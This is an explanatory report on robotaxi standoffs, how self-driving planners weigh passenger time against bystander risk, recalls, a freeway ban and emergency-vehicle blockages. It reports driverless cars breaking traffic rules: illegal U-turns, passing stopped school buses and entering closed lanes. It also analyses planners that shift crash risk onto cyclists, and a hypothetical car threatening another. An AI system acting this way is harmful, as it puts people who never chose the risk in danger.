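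Waymo had no reason to want one of its cars to beat the other, since a delay to either hurts the company. Each passenger might have preferred to go first, but Waymo designed both cars to serve the same fleet, so this was miscoordination rather than competition. Two copies of the same program can get stuck because they apply the same rule to the same situation. If each waits for the other to move, neither moves until something breaks the symmetry.

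A more serious case happened in December 2025 on a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*, two Waymos bumped slightly while turning round, and a third stopped as it approached from the other direction. Residents couldn't get out of their driveways. A worker in a safety vest eventually opened the door of one car. It then backed up by itself and let another drive away. Waymo called the incident a learning opportunity.

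California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* quotes an AI expert, Banafa, who blames the standoff on excessive caution in tight spaces. He says each car acts independently to stay safe, which causes confusion when two meet. The article also mentions six Waymos that blocked the way to a San Francisco motorway in April 2024.

A Waymo can also block a road with no other robot involved. Miami New Times reports that one got stuck on a causeway in January and held up at least a dozen cars. Another stopped diagonally across a slip road at the edge of its service area, and its passenger said they were trapped for 45 minutes. A standoff between rivals is therefore weak evidence that the cars were competing.

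Austin had another standoff in early November 2026. Chase Dowling, a passenger in a Cybercab, posted a photo of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with his car. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* that Dowling said the Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane just as a second Waymo came up behind him. The Cybercab was blocked at both ends and could not move. If Dowling is right, the cause was a bad turn rather than teamwork by the Waymos, and a human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been just as stuck.

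### How often rival robotaxis now meet

Since a state law took effect in late May 2026, Texas has published the number of driverless cars each company has registered. Quartz (2026) reported the first figures: 577 for Waymo, 42 for Tesla and 35 for Zoox. A smaller company, Avride, had 317. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026) gives Waymo's number on 1 September, and Platform Aeronaut also gives Tesla's. The November figures come from Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026).

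| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Tesla | Possible Waymo–Tesla pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 577 | 42 | 24,234 |
| 1 September | 736 | 314 | 231,104 |
| 10 November | 1,297 | 1,302 | 1,688,694 |

The last column is the product of the two fleet sizes, because an encounter between a Waymo and a Tesla needs one car from each fleet. If every car were equally likely to meet every other, these encounters would have become about 70 times as common in less than six months, although neither fleet grew that fast.

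The true increase is probably smaller. Teslarati points out that the registry lists the cars a company may run, and some of them are in testing or out of service. The cars are also spread across several cities, and only those in the same city can meet. The 凤凰网 article puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250, without giving a source. Encounters with Zoox cars are probably much rarer if its fleet is still close to its May figure.

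Texas has a large share of Waymo's cars. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company's entire driverless fleet numbered 4,488 in late November. Rival fleets also meet in more cities as they expand. Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty* reports that in November Tesla began offering Cybercab rides in Dallas, where it already ran other robotaxis.

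Herger (2026) argues in *First Robotaxi Triell* that companies trained their cars to deal with erratic human drivers, but that other robotaxis are erratic in a different way. If so, experience with human traffic may only partly prepare a robotaxi for encounters with other robotaxis. Most of these encounters probably pass without trouble, though, and go unfilmed.

### The game of chicken in numbers

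Two cars that meet where only one can pass are playing something like a game of chicken. Suppose each car either goes or yields. The payoffs below measure how well a car does, with 0 as the best result.

| This car's choice | The other car goes | The other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Go | −100 | 0 |
| Yield | −2 | −1 |

If both cars yield, each loses a little time hesitating. If only one yields, it waits slightly longer. If both go, they crash.

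Each car's best choice is the opposite of the other's. One car going and the other yielding is therefore an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing its choice alone. But there are two such equilibria, one for each car that might go first, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. Two drivers might settle who goes first with a wave, and rival companies could agree on a protocol for giving way.

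Without such a rule, there is also an equilibrium in which both cars choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other car goes. A car that goes can then expect −100*p*. A car that yields can expect −2*p* − (1 − *p*), which equals −1 − *p*. The car is willing to do either only if the two are equal:

100*p* = 1 + *p*, so *p* = 1/99.

Each car therefore goes with probability 1/99. If they choose independently, both go in 1/99 × 1/99 of their meetings, or 1 in 9,801.

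So far, each car's payoffs have included only its own losses. Suppose a crash also does 100 of harm to people on the pavement. If the payoffs leave this harm out, the cars behave as before. If each car's payoffs include all of it, a car that goes when the other goes loses 200. The equation becomes 200*p* = 1 + *p*, so *p* = 1/199, and both cars go in 1 of 39,601 meetings. At 1,000 meetings a day, that is a crash about every 40 days instead of every 10.

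Passengers would also be slightly better off if the companies counted the bystanders. If both cars go with probability *p*, each car's own average payoff is −1 − 99*p*². This is −1.0101 when *p* is 1/99 and −1.0025 when *p* is 1/199, because the reduction in crashes outweighs the extra waiting. However, if its rivals drove this carefully, a company could save its own passengers time by having its cars go more often, so the careful result is unstable if each company looks after only its own passengers.

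It also matters which bystanders the cars count. People queuing behind two hesitating cars lose time too. If both cars also counted a loss of 1 for this delay whenever both yielded, yielding would mean a loss of 2 whatever the other car did. Each car would go with probability 2/200, or 1/100, and both would go in 1 of 10,000 meetings, nearly the same rate as when they ignored bystanders altogether. A company that wanted to count everyone on the street would have to decide how many minutes of other people's time are worth a small risk of injury.

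Real robotaxis run software that detects objects, predicts how they will move and repeatedly chooses a path, so a car that starts to go can still stop. They do not compute this equilibrium. The Austin cars were moving slowly, so a crash would probably have done far less harm than a loss of 100 implies. The payoffs are illustrative, and the example only shows how leaving bystanders out of the calculation makes a dangerous choice more attractive.

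Another reason not to use this equilibrium as a forecast is that each car's probability of going depends on the other car's payoffs. If only the Waymo counted harm to bystanders, the formula would leave the Waymo's probability at 1/99 and lower the Zoox's to 1/199. A company's concern for pedestrians would then make only its rival's cars more careful, which would be strange.

### Threats and promises between cars

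A car can do better in this game by committing to go, as Schelling's driver does by going too fast to stop. If the other car is sure of the commitment, it yields, because it would lose 2 by yielding and 100 in a crash. The committed car then loses nothing, but if both cars commit, they crash.

In his lecture slides *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don’t Resemble Us*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer gives an example of one driverless car threatening another. The car behind asks the one in front whether its occupant would take control and pull over if it were tailgated. The car in front won't say. The car behind takes this as a yes and tells it to move aside. When the car in front accuses it of bluffing, the car behind asks whether it is willing to take that chance.

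The threat is aimed at the passenger in the front car. That car's software might correctly conclude that the car behind will brake in time, but a frightened passenger may not want to take that risk. If the passenger were likely to stay calm, the front car would benefit from disclosing it, so refusing to answer suggests that the passenger is not. A company could avoid revealing this by having all its cars give the same answer, whoever is inside.

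The Zoox and the Cybercab have no steering wheel or pedals, so their passengers cannot take control in the way Conitzer describes. This makes the passengers harder to intimidate, though one who can ask the car to pull over could still give in by doing so. The Waymo in Austin was a converted ordinary car. Nobody has reported that any of these companies uses such threats, and a company that used them would risk lawsuits as well as crashes.

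A fleet could also make a threat more believable than a single driver can. A human driver who refuses to yield is usually a stranger, so the next driver they meet won't know to expect it. If a company installs the same software in a thousand cars, its rivals can learn from an encounter with one car how the others will probably behave. The company can still change that behaviour with an update, so its rivals can't be sure it will last.

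In World Journal's account, the Zoox had already backed up as far as it could while the Waymo kept approaching. If the Waymo was advancing to make the Zoox back up, going further couldn't work because the Zoox had no room left. The advance also used up some of the space that either car needed to manoeuvre.

Commitment can be a promise as well as a threat. In another of Conitzer's examples, a car waiting for a parking space is blocking the car behind. If the first car stays put, it gets the space, worth 3, and the second car gets 0. If it moves aside, the second car can either pass, which gives the first car 4 and the second 1, or steal the space, which gives the first car 0 and the second 3. The second car does better by stealing, so the first car refuses to move. Both would gain if the second car could make a binding promise to pass. Other cars might move aside for a fleet known never to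 steal spaces, as long as they could recognise its cars.

Cooperation can break down even when two agents want almost the same thing. Conitzer describes two agents that each provide part of a service and choose the quality of their part, from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. The lower choice determines the overall quality, which matters most to both, but each also gains slightly from being the lower one. If both choose 100, each gets 111. An agent that drops to 90 gets 112 and leaves the other with 90, so the other has a reason to drop to 80. This continues until both choose 0 and get 11 each. Robotaxi companies could have a similar problem if each made its cars slightly less patient than its rivals'.

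A reputation for always yielding also has a drawback. Infobae (2026) reports that Tesla published a safety report along with clips of its robotaxis braking for other companies' cars. In one, a Tesla stops completely while a Waymo makes a wide right turn into part of its lane. In another, a Tesla brakes for an Avride car that merges from the right. Tesla chose the clips, so they don't show how often its own cars get in a rival's way.

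The clips advertise careful driving to passengers, but competitors can also learn from them that a Tesla is likely to stop. In the game above, a car that can count on the other to yield does best by going. There is no evidence that Waymo or Avride has designed its cars to take advantage of this, and a wide turn may have no strategic purpose. But if a company makes its cars cautious, its passengers may spend more time waiting for other cars.

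## How assertively a driverless car should drive for its passenger

A robotaxi must choose many times on every trip whether to go or wait, and the other party is usually a human driver, cyclist or pedestrian rather than a rival company's robot. An assertive car saves its passenger time, but it can delay the people around it or put them at more risk. Its creator sets this balance in the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path.

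### How a planner weighs time against risk

A typical planner repeats four steps several times a second:

1. It generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, such as pulling out now, creeping forward or staying put.
2. It predicts where nearby cars and people will go, and how they would react to each path.
3. It gives each path a cost for delay, discomfort and the risk of a collision.
4. It starts along the path with the lowest total cost, then begins again with fresh sensor data.

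The car's software gives a weight to each thing it tries to minimize, including risk and travel time, and these weights determine how much risk it will take to save the passenger a second. Companies do not publish these weights. Newer systems still make this trade-off, but they learn much of their driving from examples, so it may be encoded in a neural network instead of a short formula.

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic and three gaps are approaching. The penalty for using each gap is *w* × seconds of delay + discomfort + expected crashes per million attempts. The numbers below are invented.

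| Gap | Delay | Discomfort | Crashes per million | Cost if *w* = 0.2 | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 2 | 3 | 30 | 33.4 | 35 | **41** |
| 6 seconds | 10 | 1 | 5 | 8 | **16** | 46 |
| 9 seconds | 25 | 0 | 1 | **6** | 26 | 101 |

The car waits for the longest gap when the weight on delay is low, takes the middle gap when the weight is 1, and takes the shortest when it is 4. A crash is 30 times as likely in the shortest gap as in the longest. The weight on crashes is the same in all three cases, so a company could make its cars riskier and still truthfully say it had not changed the part of the formula that deals with collisions.

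Changing the software's predictions can have the same effect as changing its weights. If the software predicts that the oncoming driver will slow down for the turning car, it might estimate the risk of the 4-second gap at 8 per million instead of 30. The cost at *w* = 1 then falls from 35 to 13, and the car takes the shortest gap with its weights unchanged. If the driver does not slow down, the real risk is still 30 per million.

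Small differences add up across a fleet. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). If 500,000 trips a week each included one such turn, moving from the 6-second gap to the 4-second gap would save passengers about 1,100 hours a week but raise crashes from 2.5 a week to 15.

### Why a car cannot always yield

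Extreme caution doesn't work either. Suppose cars pass at random, one every five seconds on average, and the robotaxi needs a gap of at least *T* seconds. Its average wait is 5 × (e^(*T*/5) − 1) − *T* seconds, which is about 6 seconds for a 6-second gap, 22 seconds for a 10-second gap and 80 seconds for a 15-second gap. A car that requires a 20-second gap holds up its passenger and any drivers behind it for more than four minutes on average.

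This calculation assumes that other people don't change their behavior in response to how the robotaxi drives. If they learn that it always gives way, they have no reason to leave it a gap. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball applied the game of chicken to pedestrians in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018). Pedestrians now hesitate to step out partly because a driver might be distracted or drunk. If they could rely on every car to stop, they could cross wherever they liked, and a car on a busy shopping street might hardly move.

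A planner can avoid this without threatening anyone by creeping forward to show that the car is about to go, watching whether the other driver slows, and stopping if they don't. But creeping only works if the car sometimes follows through, so a useful robotaxi has to be somewhat assertive about taking its turn.

### Penalties for contact in a racing game

An agent trained to win needs a separate incentive not to hit people. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how Sony built Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that races in a realistic PlayStation game. Sophy learned by trial and error, gaining points for progress around the track and for overtaking, and losing points for leaving the track or hitting a wall.

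An agent rewarded only for progress and overtaking would gain points by pushing a rival out of the way, so the researchers also deducted points for contact with other cars. One penalty applied to any collision, whoever was to blame, and another to running into a car from behind. Human race stewards decide who caused a collision partly by judgement, which is hard to write as a formula.

The size of such a penalty also matters. Suppose an overtaking move is worth 10 points and has a 40% chance of causing contact. If the penalty for contact is 5 points, the move is worth 8 on average and the agent will try it. If the penalty is 50, the move is worth −10 and the agent will stay where it is. With that penalty, it would attempt a 10-point move only if the chance of contact were below 20%, so an opponent could hold it up by leaving little room.

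Four Sophy cars lost a team competition to four of the world's best human players in July 2021, 86 points to 70, and won the rematch that October, 104 to 52. Wurman and colleagues had changed the network, the rewards and the practice opponents between the two competitions, so the result doesn't show what the contact penalties contributed. The human players had also agreed to race, and nobody could be hurt, so a level of contact that was acceptable for Sophy would be far too high for a robotaxi.

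### Faster settings at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo's cars used to be extremely polite. The reporter Katherine Bindley said in an interview carried in KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the human go first.

Waymo then set out to make its cars "confidently assertive", its product director Chris Ludwick said in Bindley (2025), *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. He said Waymo needed to do this to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He also said road rules can conflict. A driver should not cross a double yellow line, but should not block traffic either, so a Waymo stuck behind a stopped delivery lorry now crosses the line to get round it.

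One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes them there happily, though they sometimes pass other cars more closely than she expects. A pedestrian was less pleased when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. These are anecdotes, but they show who gains and who loses from more assertive driving. Other drivers stuck behind a double-parked vehicle gain too, so assertive driving does not always set the passenger against everyone else.

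Waymo denies intending its cars to break rules, but in September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, watched one make an illegal U-turn. The car's planner might have been assertive enough to choose the turn despite the rule, or the software might have failed to detect the sign. Waymo did not explain the cause to Bindley.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software for privately owned cars, which a human driver must supervise, lets the driver choose among several speed profiles. In October 2025 Tesla brought back one called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, the next fastest. Mad Max saves time for the driver who selects it, but people in neighbouring lanes share the risk without having chosen it.

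The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, contacted Tesla about Mad Max that month and stressed that the human driver remains responsible. It was already investigating Tesla's software after 58 incident reports, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. That investigation began before Mad Max returned, so the reports are not evidence of the profile's effects.

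NHTSA had intervened over a Tesla driving profile before. An earlier version of the software could roll through some four-way stops at up to 5.6 miles an hour if it detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, but it is illegal, and Tesla removed the feature in a 2022 recall of nearly 54,000 cars. After the recall, the software had to make a complete stop even when rolling through would save time.

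### School buses and closed lanes

Some driving that looks impatient has a different cause. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymos repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form companies file when they recall a product.

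The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a correctly stopped car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. The feature meant to help buses thus overrode the rule that protected children getting off them. The passenger's slightly faster trip was a side effect.

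Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It sent a corrective update to the whole fleet in November 2025, but the Austin school district counted at least five more violations afterwards, BGR reports. A year later NHTSA began examining whether the remedy had failed, and most of the violations under review happened after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

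On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both. Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one.

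Passengers can also suffer from such errors. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding in a Waymo that month when it sped through a construction zone with police in pursuit. He told CBS News that he thought they were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

### The traffic break of 6 November 2026

On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol (CHP) used patrol cars to hold back all traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco while debris was removed, which Californians call a traffic break. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers blocked it with their cars, after which it stayed behind them with the other traffic. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the Waymo.

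People in another car filmed the encounter, but accounts of the video differ. Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* describes a car trying to speed past in the left lane. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes one that edged towards an opening and hesitated before a patrol car closed the gap. Part of the difference may come from the speed of the footage, since Richman notes in *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* that a version on Reddit is labelled as sped up.

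An overly assertive planner could explain the incident. The more heavily a planner penalizes delay, the more it favors overtaking two slow cars when the lane beside them is open. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions Waymo's assertive programming alongside such incidents, but gives no evidence that the programming caused this one.

It would also fit a car whose software failed to recognize what the patrol cars were doing. If the software classified the lane ahead as open, its planner would have added no penalty for entering a closed lane. The car might then have overtaken even if the planner had put less weight on delay.

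Waymo's later recall points towards this second explanation. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. The recall covers 11 incidents in October and November. Patrol vehicles marked some of the closures, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. But none of these accounts gives a specific cause for the incident on Interstate 280. Waymo's records should show whether the car had registered the lanes as closed when it moved forward. Without them, the cause is not established, and the video is poor evidence of how assertive Waymo has made its cars.

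A second recall, filed the same day, also involved a car going too early. In May, a Waymo stopped for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. According to Tiền Phong, the software did not keep following the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight.

### Tickets, recalls and a freeway ban

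After the illegal U-turn in San Bruno, the police could only call the company, because California law then let them ticket only human drivers. Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025) describes a state law that would let police report violations to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) starting the following July. A Teamsters union official compared these reports to giving a driver "a courtesy note instead of an expensive ticket." Arizona and Texas already let officers cite a driverless car's registered owner.

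In April 2026 the California DMV adopted rules that let police cite the companies themselves and let the department restrict part of a fleet's operations, Freedom Bunker reports. On 11 November the DMV used its power to restrict operations to bar driverless Waymos from every freeway in the state, citing the traffic break and an incident in which three Waymos entered a construction zone near Burlingame. CBS News reports that before its cars can return to the freeways, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

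Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* says this could make rides longer and change what they cost. That gives Waymo a much stronger reason to fix the problem than a few tickets would, since a company with half a million trips a week could treat fines as a minor expense. But because the ban covers all freeway driving, it also lengthens trips that would have gone well on the freeway.

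It also covers only one kind of road. On surface streets, regulators can penalize an illegal turn, but a robotaxi that takes a 4-second gap in traffic instead of a 6-second one may break no rule.

### Whose safety the car should count

The best-known research on passengers and bystanders concerns a much starker choice, in which a driverless car can save pedestrians only by crashing and killing its own passenger. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys that asked a total of 1,928 people in the United States about this choice.

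In one survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, only 23% approved. In another survey, people imagined themselves in the car with a family member and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to buy a driverless car. The median rating was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people.

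People approved of self-sacrificing cars in general but did not want to own one. A company that sold them would lose customers to a company that protected its passengers first. A law could require every company to sell self-sacrificing cars, but respondents disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law could lead to more deaths if driverless cars are safer than human drivers and the law puts people off buying them.

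These are answers to hypothetical questions, and a robotaxi passenger makes a smaller commitment than a buyer. A more basic objection is that such emergencies hardly ever happen, because a car that has time to compare the number of deaths on each side usually has time to brake. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that ordinary situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing or turning across traffic, raise more important moral questions. If a car gives a cyclist half a metre less room when passing, its passenger saves a little time, and the cyclist bears nearly all of the small added risk.

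The surveys still help with these cases, because the conflict of interest is the same. Suppose the oncoming traffic in the three-gap example is cyclists, who would suffer nine-tenths of the harm in any crash. A planner that counts everyone's harm and sets *w* at 1 takes the 6-second gap, as before. A planner that counts only the passenger's tenth scores the 4-second gap at 8, the 6-second gap at 11.5 and the 9-second gap at 25.1. It takes the 4-second gap, which has the lowest score but exposes the cyclists to six times the risk of the 6-second gap. Nobody in this example has to choose who dies, and the passenger may never notice which planner the car uses.

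A robotaxi company still has reasons to consider the risk to cyclists, including lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Those reasons are weakest for small risks that seldom lead to an accident on any one street.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers do, despite the incidents above. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of trips with nobody at the wheel. It found that Waymos had 92% fewer crashes per mile that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the same cities did, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. At junctions, where cars have to judge gaps, Waymos had 96% fewer crashes with other vehicles that caused an injury.

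Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. The study covers driving up to January 2025, mainly before the shift that Bindley described, and excludes freeways. It therefore provides little evidence on whether the more assertive settings are safe, and none on construction workers behind a line of cones.

Waymo's own later figures don't show serious crashes becoming more common. In December 2025 Bindley reported Waymo's claim that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers. By the following autumn, according to Rivers, the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes. If the two figures measure the same thing, Waymo's rate fell from 9% to 5% of the human rate. But Waymo was adding cities and improving its software throughout, so assertive driving could have raised the risk while something else lowered it by more.

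Raw crash counts can be misleading. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymos were involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes that California recorded between January and 19 November 2026. Waymo's share is high mostly because it drives so many of the state's driverless miles, and the count includes crashes that other drivers caused. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's own analysis found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

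Suppose the assertive settings doubled the rate at which Waymos injure pedestrians, from 8% of the human rate to 16%. A pedestrian would still be much safer with a Waymo approaching than with an average human driver. But half of those injuries would result from shortening passengers' trips, and Waymo could prevent them by making its cars wait a little longer.

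## Robotaxis in the way of ambulances and fire engines

A stopped robotaxi seldom hits anyone, but it can harm a patient by delaying an ambulance. Crash rates do not include such delays.

### The night of 1 March 2026 in Austin

At 1:58 a.m. on 1 March 2026, the first emergency call came in about a shooting near Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin. The gunman killed three people and injured 15, and police shot him dead. City officials later told two council committees about the robotaxis nearby, the Austin Chronicle reports.

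About eight minutes after the call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, which took another route. The car was on its way to pick up Matthew Turnage, who had left a club and ordered a ride through Uber, according to The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian*. A bystander's video shows the car sideways across the street, rolling forward a little and stopping again. A police officer spoke to the company through the car's speakers, then got in and drove it into a parking garage.

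Sources differ on how long it took to clear the road. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* says the officer did it within a minute and a half of arriving, while police officials later said it took a few minutes. Both may be right, since the car was in the way before the officer arrived.

Waymo told Fox News, in *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting*, that the car had met a blocked road, begun a U-turn and "briefly yielded" partway through when the ambulance appeared. If so, the software may have detected the ambulance and followed a rule of stopping for sirens, which works well at the kerb but blocks the street when a car is halfway through a U-turn. Waymo's account doesn't explain why an officer then had to move the car. The company gave officials a fuller explanation in confidence and declined to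 attend the committees' meeting on 29 April.

A second blockage that night attracted less attention. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light changed several times. The cars moved only after the crews contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

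Those cars should probably not have been there. The city's dispatch system automatically emails robotaxi companies about emergencies, and according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025), the city expects the companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour. On 1 March, Waymo was slow to set up this exclusion zone and made it much smaller than the city expected.

Robert Luckritz, who heads the local ambulance service, said the next day that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes." CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* quotes him explaining that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds. That figure is for the first crews, not the ambulance on Nueces Street, but it is still a good reason to think that one late ambulance mattered little, because more than 20 crews and vehicles responded. In April, officials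 repeated that the car on Nueces Street had not affected patient care. That does not settle whether the queue at Sixth and Guadalupe did.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains.

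This is a reasonable precaution when one light fails. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the staff could not keep up, and the cars stood in the road until someone answered. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. If each operator gets ten requests at once and each check takes a minute, the last car waits ten minutes.

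*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some accounts describe these as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. Waymo also said its cars had crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least three Waymos that directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. The others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. People had to retrieve Waymos in person at least 63 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the company's emergency hotline 31 times. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. A California law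 that took full effect in July 2026 requires companies to connect emergency crews to a person within 30 seconds.

Waymo argued that the failed traffic lights were the main cause of the gridlock. The failed lights would have slowed traffic even without robotaxis, but human drivers did not have to wait for a remote operator before crossing. Waymo has since changed its system so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, and the cars can then cross dark intersections without contacting a remote operator.

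That should prevent the same queue from forming again. But it may not help if the cars lose contact with the company, and the December power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire, when ambulances need the roads most.

### Why a company's safest choice may be to stop

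Suppose a robotaxi has stopped across a street and its software cannot determine whether reversing is safe. Reversing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash that would do $100,000 of damage, including injuries, so the expected cost is $10. Waiting two minutes for a remote operator costs the company $1 in lost fares. The car waits, which is the right decision if the street is empty.

Now suppose an ambulance is behind the car, and each minute of delay raises the patient's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a two-minute wait costs the patient an expected $20,000. Reversing would be the better choice even if a crash were a hundred times as likely, because its expected cost would be only $1,000. These numbers are invented. The patient's loss is an externality, and a planner that leaves it out will keep the car where it is.

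A company does bear part of this harm through bad publicity and pressure from officials. But crashes are much easier to count. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, requires companies to report them by fixed deadlines. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) points out that crash statistics do not capture blocked emergency crews. A company could therefore improve its published safety record by making its cars stop more often, even if some of those stops delayed ambulances.

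Making the cars keep moving would not solve the problem either. In October 2025 a Waymo drove into the scene of a fire in Austin, backed over a hose, and got stuck when the hose filled with water. A robotaxi at an emergency may have no default as safe as a trading halt is for a market. It has to recognise what is happening and clear the right piece of road.

A robotaxi also has to follow directions from people, not just traffic signals. William White, an Austin police lieutenant, told the committees that driverless cars had struggled since July 2023 to follow officers directing traffic, and that they obeyed traffic lights more reliably than they obeyed officers. This is a particular weakness at emergencies, where police often wave drivers through a red light or hold them at a green one.

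### What rivalry adds

Rivalry did not cause the blockages in Austin or San Francisco. The cars that officials described on 1 March were all Waymos, and during the power cut Waymo's cars overwhelmed the company's own staff. The same blockages could have happened if Waymo had been the only robotaxi company in either city.

The problem also predates the present rivalry in Austin. San Francisco's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023 by August, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), slides from the City & County of San Francisco. That summer, Austin fire officials pressed Cruise, which then ran robotaxis in the city, to keep its cars from obstructing fire stations, according to Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023).

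Separate fleets make an emergency harder to manage. If Waymo learns that one of its cars is blocking Nueces Street, it can reroute its other cars. Tesla's and Zoox's cars will avoid the street only if someone tells those companies or the cars detect the blockage themselves. Each company also uses the city's emails to set its own exclusion zone, so a street closed to one fleet may be open to another.

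Emergency crews must also learn several ways to move a car. An officer could drive the Waymo away because it had a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab has none, and its instructions for emergency crews are more than 70 pages long. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, a firefighter has to move it by touchscreen. If the screen doesn't work, the crew must call Tesla and show identification to a camera on the car. Matthew McElearney, an Austin fire captain, worries about gloves, sweaty hands, cracked screens and cars without power. When he raised these concerns, no one had reported a Cybercab getting in the way of an emergency.

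The companies also differ widely in their policies, standards and qualifications for remote operators, according to a letter that US Senator Markey (2026) sent to NHTSA after investigating them. A dispatcher who has learned what one company's remote staff can do may be wrong about what another's can do.

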